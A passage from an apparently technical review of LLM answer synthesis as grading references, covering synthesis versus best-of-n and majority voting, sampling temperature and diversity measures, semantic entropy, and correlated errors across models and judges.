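The synthesiser may also write about the samples instead of answering the question. The synthesis prompts in *Thomson* (2026) forbid any mention of the candidates, because phrases like "combining the best of both responses" otherwise turn up in the merged answer. In a reference, such a phrase would give the judge an irrelevant point of comparison.

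### Synthesis compared with selection

Jayalath and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks, without any training. In HealthBench, physicians wrote grading criteria for health conversations, and GPT-4o checked each answer against those criteria. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and a program graded the answers. In the best-of-eight column, the model itself picked the best of its eight answers.

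| Model and benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Best-of-eight | Synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 0.36 | – | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 4B, HealthBench | 0.39 | – | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | 0.29 | – | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 4B, MATH-500 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

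The standard errors are about 0.01 on HealthBench and 0.02 on MATH-500. Synthesis did best on HealthBench with all three models. On MATH-500 it was clearly best only with Qwen, and with Llama it was no better than a majority vote. Jayalath and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to identify and resolve the differences between answers.

The lead may also be smaller than this table suggests. Where the paper compares synthesis with the trained models, it gives lower scores for synthesis than the table does (0.39, 0.42 and 0.32 on HealthBench, and 0.81 for Qwen on MATH-500), possibly from separate runs. If these scores are more accurate, synthesis only equals best-of-eight for Llama on HealthBench and a majority vote for Qwen on MATH-500.

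Even the highest HealthBench score is only 0.44 out of 1, so a reference of that quality would leave out much of what the physicians were looking for. A judge relying on it could hardly reward an answer for supplying the missing parts.

On MATH-500, synthesis usually gave the same final answer as a majority vote, and when the two differed, the synthesised answer was usually right. Over seven runs, Qwen's synthesised answer differed from the majority on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86.3% of those cases. Gemma's differed on 7.4% and was right in 81.5% of them.

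Gemma's figures seem inconsistent with the table. If two different answers can't both be right, synthesis gained on 6.0% of questions and lost on at most 1.4%, so it should be at least 4.6 points ahead of the vote, not 1 point. The program compares final answers as strings of characters, so some of the disagreements may have been only differences in notation, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

On about 1% of questions, or roughly five of the 500, synthesis was right even though all eight samples were wrong. In one example, z₀ = 1/137 + i, each later term is zₙ = (zₙ₋₁ + i) / (zₙ₋₁ − i), and the task is to find z₂₀₀₂. The sequence repeats every three steps, and 2002 is one more than a multiple of three, so the answer equals z₁:

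z₁ = (1/137 + 2i) / (1/137) = 1 + 274i

One sample got this division wrong, giving (1 + 274i) / 137. Another wrongly multiplied and divided by 137 at about the same place. The synthesised answer kept the sound reasoning and divided correctly. No selection method could have produced a correct answer, because all eight samples were wrong.

Such cases don't prove that the synthesiser combined anything, because a ninth attempt at a hard problem will sometimes succeed by luck after eight failures. To test this, Jayalath and colleagues gave the synthesiser only one of Qwen's samples. Its accuracy was 0.80, barely above the 0.79 of the sample itself. With eight samples it reached 0.85, while the majority vote reached 0.81. Rewriting one answer therefore explains very little of the gain, and counting votes explains only part of it. The synthesiser seems to use the reasoning in the samples as well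 as their conclusions.

### Why training stops helping

This dependence on disagreement also limits how much a model can learn from its own synthesised references. Early in training, the eight answers differ, and the reference is better than most of them. The answers closest to the reference earn the highest rewards, so the model learns to produce similar ones. Its answers often end up better than its first references, but they also become more alike, so the synthesiser has fewer differences to reconcile.

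The training rule subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so only differences within the group affect training. If all eight maths answers match the reference, every reward is 1 and every difference from the average is 0. The model then learns nothing from that question, whether or not the shared answer is correct. When Jayalath and colleagues applied synthesis to the fully trained models' answers, the merged answers were hardly better than the models' ordinary ones.

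The same applies when the purpose is grading rather than training. If eight samples agree in every respect, the synthesised reference will probably be no better than any one of them. Someone with a limited budget could check for agreement first and synthesise a reference only where the samples differ.

### Larger models and trained synthesisers

Jayalath and colleagues tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models in use today. Khairi and colleagues used Command A, which has 111 billion. It produced five answers to each open-ended prompt and then merged them itself. GPT-4o compared both the merged answers and answers picked by a reward model with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of eleven languages, the merged answers won more often than the picked ones.

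In Khairi and colleagues' translation tests, the merged translation scored higher on average than the best of the five samples in three of ten target languages (German, Russian and Chinese). They had used a human translation to identify the best sample, so even a perfect selector would have done worse than merging in those languages. They also found large gains for Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model, but Command A did the merging there too, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's own knowledge.

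They report that a synthesiser must be above a certain size to work without special training, and that the method is weaker on tightly constrained maths problems. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit this. When Qwen3 1.7B merged its own solutions, it scored below the majority vote on AIME24 (63.6% against 67.9%) and slightly below it on AIME25, but slightly above it on two sets of problems from another competition, HMMT.

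Zhao and colleagues then trained the small model to merge solutions, and it beat the vote on all four sets, scoring 70.7% on AIME24. The gains were largest where the samples disagreed most. Yet at least one of the eight solutions was right 76.5% of the time on AIME24, so even the trained synthesiser sometimes failed to use a correct answer among the eight. The training also required about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. Nobody has an equivalent supply for health advice, and a synthesiser trained on maths may not reconcile medical recommendations well.

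### Committing to an answer or reporting the spread

The seven-to-two-to-one split among the Nobel answers could lead to two different references. One gives a single answer: "Wilhelm Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics." The other includes all three: "It was most likely Röntgen, but it could also have been Lorentz and Zeeman, or Becquerel." The second describes the samples better, but the first is usually the better reference for grading.

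Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) study summaries of the second sort in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. They want models to give users these summaries as an honest account of the models' uncertainty. Their measure, SelfReflect, tests whether a summary carries the same information as the samples. It takes a fresh answer from the model and hides one word. A second model predicts the hidden word once from the summary and once from the full set of samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over many words and answers, so a lower score is better.

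They work through the same Nobel question with seven answers of their own. A summary that names only Röntgen scores 0.102, where lower is better. Adding the other laureates as possibilities improves the score to 0.084, and mentioning X-rays improves it to 0.078. A summary that instead calls Becquerel the most likely winner, with the others as possibilities, scores 0.092, so a summary that favours the wrong person beats one that gives only the right answer. SelfReflect measures faithfulness to the samples rather than truth, so this is not a fault in it, but it makes the measure unsuitable for choosing references.

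Suppose a judge must decide whether the candidate answer "Henri Becquerel" agrees with the reference that reports the spread. A lenient judge may accept Becquerel because the reference lists him as a possibility, and it may accept Lorentz and Zeeman for the same reason. If it graded all ten samples this way, it would pass the three wrong answers along with the seven right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A very literal judge might make the opposite mistake and fail "It was Röntgen" for being more certain than the reference. With the reference that names only Röntgen, the lenient judge could easily grade all ten samples correctly.

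Kirchhof and colleagues did not use their summaries as references, so it isn't clear how often real judges would make these mistakes. On a set of factual questions, summaries of several samples contained the true answer 76.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a single greedy answer. This doesn't necessarily favour reporting the spread in a reference, because when the true answer appears among several others, the judge can't tell from the reference which one is true.

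When the majority is wrong, the reference can make the judge fail a correct answer, as in the earlier example where the reference named Jupiter and the correct answer was Saturn. A reference that mentions both planets may let Saturn pass, but it will also let Jupiter pass, so the grade would no longer separate the correct answer from the wrong one.

It seems better to record the spread separately from the reference. The judge can then compare answers with "Röntgen", and a person can use the level of agreement, here only seven of ten samples, to choose which questions to check first. Measuring the spread still requires drawing the samples. Kirchhof and colleagues also asked a large Qwen model to reason about the possible answers and summarise them without sampling, and the summaries were often misleading. In 36% of all questions, the model listed several possibilities in its summary even though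 its samples all gave the same answer.

Compute as Teacher's maths prompt requires the merged reference to give one final answer, even when the samples disagree. Its prompt for health questions doesn't require this, so if some samples recommend seeing a doctor today and others recommend waiting a week, the merged reference might give only one recommendation or mention both.

### References that are fuller than any single answer

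An instruction to preserve the key insights of every sample can also produce a reference that covers far more points than any one sample, which lowers grades. Suppose there are ten points worth making about a question and each sample makes each point independently with probability 0.4. A typical sample makes four points. The chance that a point appears in at least one of eight samples is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 0.98, so a reference that keeps everything will contain nearly all ten. If the grade is the share of the reference's points that an answer covers, a typical sample gets about 0.4, and a good short answer with the three most important points gets about 0.3.

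The Nobel question shows how unfair this can be. Merging the seven correct answers might produce a reference with four points: Röntgen received the prize, he received it in 1901, it was for discovering X-rays, and the rays are sometimes named after him. The candidate answer "Wilhelm Röntgen" is correct and complete but covers only one of them. A judge that checks only the conclusion will pass it, but one that rewards overall similarity will prefer a longer answer. It might even give some credit to an answer that describes X-rays at length and names the wrong physicist.

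Real samples are less independent than this calculation assumes, since the most important points tend to appear in most of them. Merging can also leave the length almost unchanged. In one comparison, Jayalath and colleagues found that synthesised answers averaged 639 tokens and the original samples 634. The merged answers often summarised steps that the samples had worked out in full. A text of the same length can still contain more separate points. The length limit in the prompt for health questions restricts the number of words but doesn't determine which points to leave out.

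Merging can also lose content. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of their biomedical system, summarising the outputs of several models slightly improved the F1 score, which balances completeness against precision, but reduced completeness. Human graders still rated the summaries substantially higher. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Shamay, 2026), the task was to extract every relevant item from workplace messages. A model that merged five lists did no better than a program that kept every item that appeared on any of them. The study was small, with one model and one person's messages, but it suggests that synthesis is useful mainly when something has to be left out or reconciled.

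The extra detail can also make synthesised answers look better than they are. A fuller answer may score higher because it is more useful, or only because the judge is biased towards longer answers. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) sensibly reports word counts alongside the score differences between merged and individual answers.

One remedy is to keep only the points on which several samples agree. In the calculation above, a reference limited to points that appear in at least four of the eight samples would contain about four points on average, the same as a typical answer. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* uses a more refined method, which lines up the samples in a graph showing where their content is shared and where it differs, then builds the new answer from that graph. This made biographies more factually precise, probably because invented details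 tend to vary from one sample to the next. But a point can be important even if few samples include it. If only one of eight answers about a painkiller warns that it is dangerous with another common drug, a rule that keeps only shared points will drop the warning.

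## How temperature changes the variety of sampled answers

If all eight samples answer "Jupiter", the synthesiser has little reason to write anything else. Varied samples are more likely to include the right answer at least once, and a mistake in one sample is easier to notice than a mistake in all of them. Raising the temperature is the obvious way to get more variety, but it also tends to make each answer worse. If one sample is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the synthesiser has to recognise the right one, and even a trained synthesiser can fail to do that.

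The value of variety also depends on how the samples are combined. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) compares two selection methods. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer succeeds if the right answer appears at least once, so variety helps if it includes that answer. A majority vote over many samples selects the model's most probable answer, so more variety helps only if it makes the right answer the most common one. Synthesis falls between the two, since the synthesised answer usually matches the majority answer but can differ from it.

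### Different words and different meanings

Here are two sets of answers to the question about the planet with the most known moons.

| Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- |
| Saturn has the most. | Saturn has the most known moons. |
| The answer is Saturn. | Jupiter has the most known moons. |
| It must be Saturn. | Uranus has the most known moons. |
| No planet beats Saturn. | Neptune has the most known moons. |

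Distinct n-grams, a common measure of variety in wording, divides the number of different word sequences of a given length by the total number. For pairs of words, set A scores 12/12 = 1 and set B scores 8/20 = 0.4. But set B has more semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, because it contains four different answers while set A contains only one.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also move in opposite directions in real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6. On creative-writing prompts, one post-trained version scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54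 to 0.20. Someone who measured only the wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

### Counting meanings

Semantic entropy measures how evenly a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it tends to be higher where models invent answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. A model answers the same question several times. A second model then checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

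H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Of the ten Nobel answers, seven were Röntgen, two were Lorentz and Zeeman, and one was Becquerel, which gives H = 0.80. The exponential of H is the effective number of meanings, here e^0.80 ≈ 2.2. It would be 1 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 3 if there were three equally common meanings.

The result depends on how strictly the second model groups the answers. "Röntgen, for discovering X-rays" implies "Röntgen", but not the reverse, so a strict rule separates them. If three of the seven Röntgen answers mention X-rays, the split becomes four, three, two and one, and the effective number of meanings rises to 3.6. For someone interested only in who won the prize, the stricter grouping overstates the disagreement. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is right. If seven answers named Becquerel and one named Röntgen, the entropy would still be 0.80.

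### Answers that no sample contains

A small set of samples usually understates how varied a model's answers are, because meanings that don't appear in it add nothing to the estimated entropy. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the probability that none of n independent samples will contain it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the answer | Chance that eight samples miss it | Samples needed to bring this below 5% |
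| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 30% | 6% | 9 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |

So if a model gives the right answer one time in ten, eight samples will often leave the synthesiser without it.

Temperature can change p itself. Suppose the choice between Jupiter and Saturn comes down to a single token, and Jupiter's score is 2 higher. The model then answers Saturn in 2% of runs at T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. Eight samples miss Saturn 86%, 36% and 8% of the time respectively. Jupiter remains the more likely answer throughout, so a higher temperature makes Saturn more likely to reach the synthesiser but doesn't put it in the majority. (Longer answers are less simple, since many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion.)

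Statistical methods such as the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for species they haven't yet observed, can estimate how likely the next sample is to give a new answer. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples whose meaning appears only once. In the Nobel example, Becquerel is the only answer that appears once in the ten samples, so the estimate is 1/10. The estimate is 0 whenever every meaning has appeared at least twice, which is too optimistic for small samples.

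*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a different way to estimate the total probability of the unseen answers. The method starts with a guess, m, and scales down the observed shares so that they and m add up to 100%. It then divides m among an estimated number of unseen answers and calculates how much probability ten samples would be expected to miss. The final estimate is the value of m that equals the result of this calculation. If there is one unseen answer in the Nobel example, m is about 9.5%. In simulations with ten draws, entropy estimates based on this method had the lowest average error of those tested whenever there were more than ten possible answers.

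McCabe and colleagues also correct for unseen meanings. They compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100, and their corrected estimates were closer to it than the ordinary formula's for all five models on all four question sets. On biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error for Gemma 2 9B from 1.64 to 0.78.

Such estimates can show that more samples are needed, but they can't identify the missing answer. They also don't help when all the samples agree. If eight samples all answer "Jupiter", both Good–Turing and SENECA estimate the total probability of unseen answers as zero, although an answer with a probability of 31% would be absent from eight samples about 5% of the time.

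### Accuracy at different temperatures

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the probability of a correct answer changes with temperature. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models, on programming, maths and questions about what characters in a story believe. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding was right, more randomness only made the model less reliable. If it was wrong, the success rate rose to a single peak as randomness increased, then fell. In the second group, a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong first choice on many easy questions.

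No single temperature can be best for both kinds of question, so Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of samples among several temperatures, counting a question as solved if any sample was right. For at least some numbers of samples, this did about 10% better than any fixed temperature. Most of the advantage disappeared when they instead used one temperature and adjusted it to the number of samples.

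The best temperature for majority voting also depends on the number of samples. According to *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025), single answers become less accurate as the temperature rises, while a vote over many samples becomes more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature is lower. *CarBoN* (2025) found a similar trade-off with Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500. Answers were more accurate at low temperatures, but extra samples helped little at very low ones, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6. The researchers chose 0.8 for their experiments.

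Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, show how a single random token can spoil an answer. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B adds up the price of some sports equipment. It reaches the correct total of 115 if it writes that the shoes cost 20 dollars, its most probable choice, but gets 105 if it samples 30 instead. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable whether the choice is between synonyms or between numbers, but only the variety in synonyms is harmless. Their remedy, selective sampling, trains a small classifier to predict where a random choice is risky and uses greedy decoding there.

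### What the diversity scores measure

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* that, at a temperature of only 0.5, every sampling method they tried had diversity above 93% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Higher temperatures added almost no diversity and significantly reduced accuracy. A temperature of 0.5 might therefore already give a synthesiser nearly all the variety it could use.

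But their score measures repetition in the wording. It takes the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are repeats, subtracts each from 1 and multiplies the results. They also calculated it only on correct answers from Qwen2.5 7B. Correct answers to a multiple-choice question all pick the same option, so they could score 93% without disagreeing on the conclusion.

Troshin and colleagues measured variety with distinct n-grams over 25 samples per maths problem, again counting only correct solutions. This suits their purpose because it avoids rewarding nonsense. Selective sampling gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than the alternatives. For a synthesised reference, however, the most useful variety might be a correct answer among several wrong ones, which neither score can detect.

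A score based on wording can reach its maximum even when the text is worthless. In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) measured repetition in answers to QASC, a set of science questions. Separately, they had an automatic judge compare stories by Llama 2 7B with stories from ordinary sampling at temperature 1. The table shows two methods of excluding unlikely tokens, top-p and min-p.

| Temperature | Diversity, top-p | Diversity, min-p | Story win rate, top-p | Story win rate, min-p |
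| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 62% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 4% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0% | 49% |

With top-p at temperature 2, the diversity score was perfect because random words hardly ever repeat a sequence, but the stories never won. With min-p, the stories remained readable, but the diversity score barely changed between temperatures 1 and 2.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured how much outputs varied in meaning when several models interacted over many rounds. Within a run, this variety was generally highest at intermediate temperatures. It was lower with greedy decoding and at temperature 2, where some of the text was fragmented.

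### Excluding unlikely tokens

The difference between top-p and min-p comes from the many absurd tokens in a model's vocabulary. Suppose two sensible tokens have scores of 15 and 14, and 10,000 absurd ones each have a score of 0. The combined probability of the absurd tokens rises from 0.2% at T = 1 to 77% at T = 2.

Truncation methods remove unlikely tokens before the draw:

- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens.
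- **Top-p** keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- **Min-p** keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

In the example at T = 2, the two sensible tokens have a combined probability of 23%. If the software applies the temperature before filtering tokens, top-p with p = 0.9 also keeps about 8,700 absurd tokens, top-k with k = 50 keeps 48 of them, and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps none. The p-less method of Tan and colleagues, which sets its threshold at the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, also keeps only the two sensible ones.

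Truncation makes high temperatures safer by removing unlikely tokens, but it can't add new options. With min-p in this example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 only makes the probabilities of the two sensible tokens more even.

### Repetition within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give varied answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 responses per request from each of 25 models, using 100 requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. With min-p sampling at temperature 2, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Responses to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

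Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. Drawing the eight samples from several models may therefore give the synthesiser less independent evidence than expected from the number of models.

Answers to unrelated requests are an easy baseline to exceed, however, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the original responses, including pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. So a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two responses express the same idea, and the lowest similarities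 reported between models are no higher than one would expect from responses with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues still found a real effect, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. They also had a model label the ideas directly, and 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. People might choose the river nearly as often, but nobody has collected a comparable set of human answers.

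The evidence is clearer for questions with definite answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which sampled at temperature 1, five samples from Qwen 2.5 7B contained only 1.45 different answers on average, and five from Llama 3.1 8B contained 1.92. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 samples from post-trained Olmo models varied in meaning about as much as 1.3 completely different answers would.

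Some of this agreement is desirable, since if a model is usually right, its samples should mostly agree. One post-trained Olmo version solved 93% of the GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, compared with 56% for the original model. But on the maths tasks, more than half of the loss of variety remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, every model was less accurate with a majority vote over 16 samples than with a single greedy answer. A synthesiser given samples that mostly contain the same misconception would probably repeat it.

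Raising the temperature often does little to restore variety lost in training. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a higher temperature clearly widened the range of moves that the original Qwen3 8B made in games, but hardly changed the range for a fine-tuned version. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1 changed only 3.7% of the predictions of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on survey answers. If training has made one answer overwhelmingly probable, even a large increase in temperature may leave the alternatives too rare to appear among eight samples.

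### Is temperature 1 a good default?

There is good reason to follow the common advice to sample at temperature 1 when recording the level of agreement alongside the reference. At T = 1, the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the share of samples that name Röntgen estimates how strongly the model favours Röntgen. At T = 0.5, the same model would look more certain. McCabe and colleagues used temperature 1 when they measured uncertainty.

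The case is weaker if the aim is the best possible reference. With only eight samples, the voting experiments favour a temperature somewhat below 1. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that, on a set of programming problems, the chance that at least one of 100 programs worked was highest at temperature 2.6. But tests could identify the working program there, whereas a synthesiser would have to find it without them. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature also differs between models, and that models trained on material close to the task tend to do better at higher temperatures. None of these experiments measured the quality of synthesised references, so they are only indirect evidence.

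Temperature 1 does not guarantee varied samples either, as the 1.45 different answers from Qwen show. Other methods add variety without making every token more random. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* drew ten samples and kept a varied five. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five from 79% to 91%, although it took twice as many samples. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model reason in several languages, which gave about as much diversity at temperature 1 as English alone did at temperature 2. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by asking for an unexpected comparison. Among the responses they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

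Someone who has even a few dozen questions with known answers can compare temperatures by synthesising references at, say, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and counting how many are correct. Grouping the samples by meaning would also show whether a higher temperature had produced different answers or only different wording.

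## What a match with a synthesised reference shows

Suppose a model answers a question several times, a synthesiser combines the answers into a reference, and a candidate answer agrees with it. The argument for counting this in the candidate's favour has four premises:

1. Sampled answers err in different ways.
2. Combining them removes many of the errors.
3. The reference is therefore better than a typical sampled answer.
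4. Closeness to the reference therefore measures quality.

A match with a synthesised reference is good evidence that an answer is correct when the model's mistakes are accidental. A model that drops a minus sign in one solution will probably not drop the same one in the next seven, so the correct result stands out and the reference is probably right. A match is much weaker evidence if the model has learned something false, such as that Jupiter has the most known moons, because most of the samples will probably repeat it.

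### Mistakes that one model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that contradict the premise that samples err differently. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. On a set of science questions, large Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy could not find the self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is slightly worse than guessing.

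Even if the samples disagree, a mistake can win the vote when enough of the wrong answers are the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this overlap with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random for the same question are the same. In the Nobel example, two of the three wrong answers were "Lorentz and Zeeman" and the third was "Becquerel". One of the three possible pairs matches, so the index is 1/3.

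Althoubi drew eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models, with extended reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, so the errors that remained were harder to outvote. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the index rose from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME, from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond has three wrong options per question, so evenly spread errors would give 0.33. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

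### Mistakes that different models share

A natural reply is to draw the samples from several models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, also found that using different models helped when choosing among twelve solutions from Qwen3 235B. On a set of olympiad problems, a majority vote among the twelve was right 65.4% of the time, while choosing the answer most common among four models from different developers was right 72.6% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond the improvement was only 2.6 points, which could be noise. Many of Liu's accuracies are surprisingly low for such capable models, so the size of the gains may not carry over. Liu also measured how often all the models agreed on the same wrong answer, an error that checking for agreement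 can't detect. This happened on none of the AIME questions, 3% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

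In yes-or-no judgements, two wrong answers to the same question are necessarily identical, so variety can only come from models erring on different items. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 such verdicts from 28 models. They estimated how strongly the errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that a second vote adds nothing. The median was 1.00 between repeated samples from the same model at temperature 0.7. Between open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.6. If every voter has accuracy p (above one half) and every pair has correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote can never fall below

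ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, this is 25%. So even an unlimited number of voters would only reduce the error rate from 30% to 25%.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, the three provided as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. When the researchers added five weaker open-weight judges to a group of six strong ones (these three and three Gemini models), the group provided more independent information, and its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs instead of 90.0%. But a group of only GPT, Claude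 and Grok did better still, at 93.3%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of judge makes different errors. Jev, a decision model that writes no text, checked health answers from HealthBench against physicians' criteria and made 92 errors. In those 92 cases, three ordinary LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 27.5%, after accounting for each judge's general tendency to give that wrong verdict on the same criterion. For twelve of Jev's most confident errors, 32 of the three judges' 36 verdicts were also wrong. The physicians had been unanimous on eleven of those twelve, so ambiguous questions probably don't explain the result. Combining the judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the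 most accurate single judge.

These were errors in judging answers rather than writing them. But a synthesiser also has to judge which samples to rely on, and the final judge has to decide whether to rely on the reference. Using models from three companies for sampling, synthesis and judging may therefore give less protection than it appears to, especially since different models also tend to give similar answers.

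### What voting can correct

Whether combining answers removes errors also depends on how much a model's accuracy varies between questions. For example, two models might both be right 70% of the time on average. Model A has a 70% chance of being right on every question, independently each time. Model B is right 95% of the time on the 70% of questions it finds easy, and about 12% of the time on the other 30%. For simplicity, all wrong answers to a question are the same, so an answer needs at least five of nine votes to win.

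| | One answer is right | Majority of nine is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, all questions | 70% | 90% |
| Model B, easy questions | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Model B, hard questions | 12% | 0.2% |
| Model B, all questions | 70% | 70% |

Voting adds about 3.5 percentage points to model B's score by removing occasional errors on the easy questions, but takes away as much by removing occasional correct answers on the hard ones. More samples would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the share of wrong majorities approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is right less than half the time. That share is 30% for model B.

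*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a real example that looks much more like model B. GPT-OSS-120B checked coding work against a set of criteria nine times. On 80.2% of the criteria it was usually right, and a majority of seven votes was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of nine was never right. That last result is true by definition, because the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the criteria into the two groups. The 10.5% is more informative, because a judge that was merely unsure about these criteria would have been right nearly half the time.

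Average accuracy can also rise when accuracy falls on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 problems of GPQA-Diamond. Majority voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model. But it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because gains on a smaller number of problems outweighed these losses.

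The figures for model B are too pessimistic when wrong answers vary. If 12% of its answers to a hard question are right and the rest are spread evenly over 22 different mistakes, each mistake makes up only 4% of the answers. The right answer is then the most common one and will win the vote if there are enough samples. Voting on hard questions can therefore work well in free-form maths, where there are many ways to be wrong, but badly where one misconception causes most of the wrong answers.

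### What a synthesiser could add

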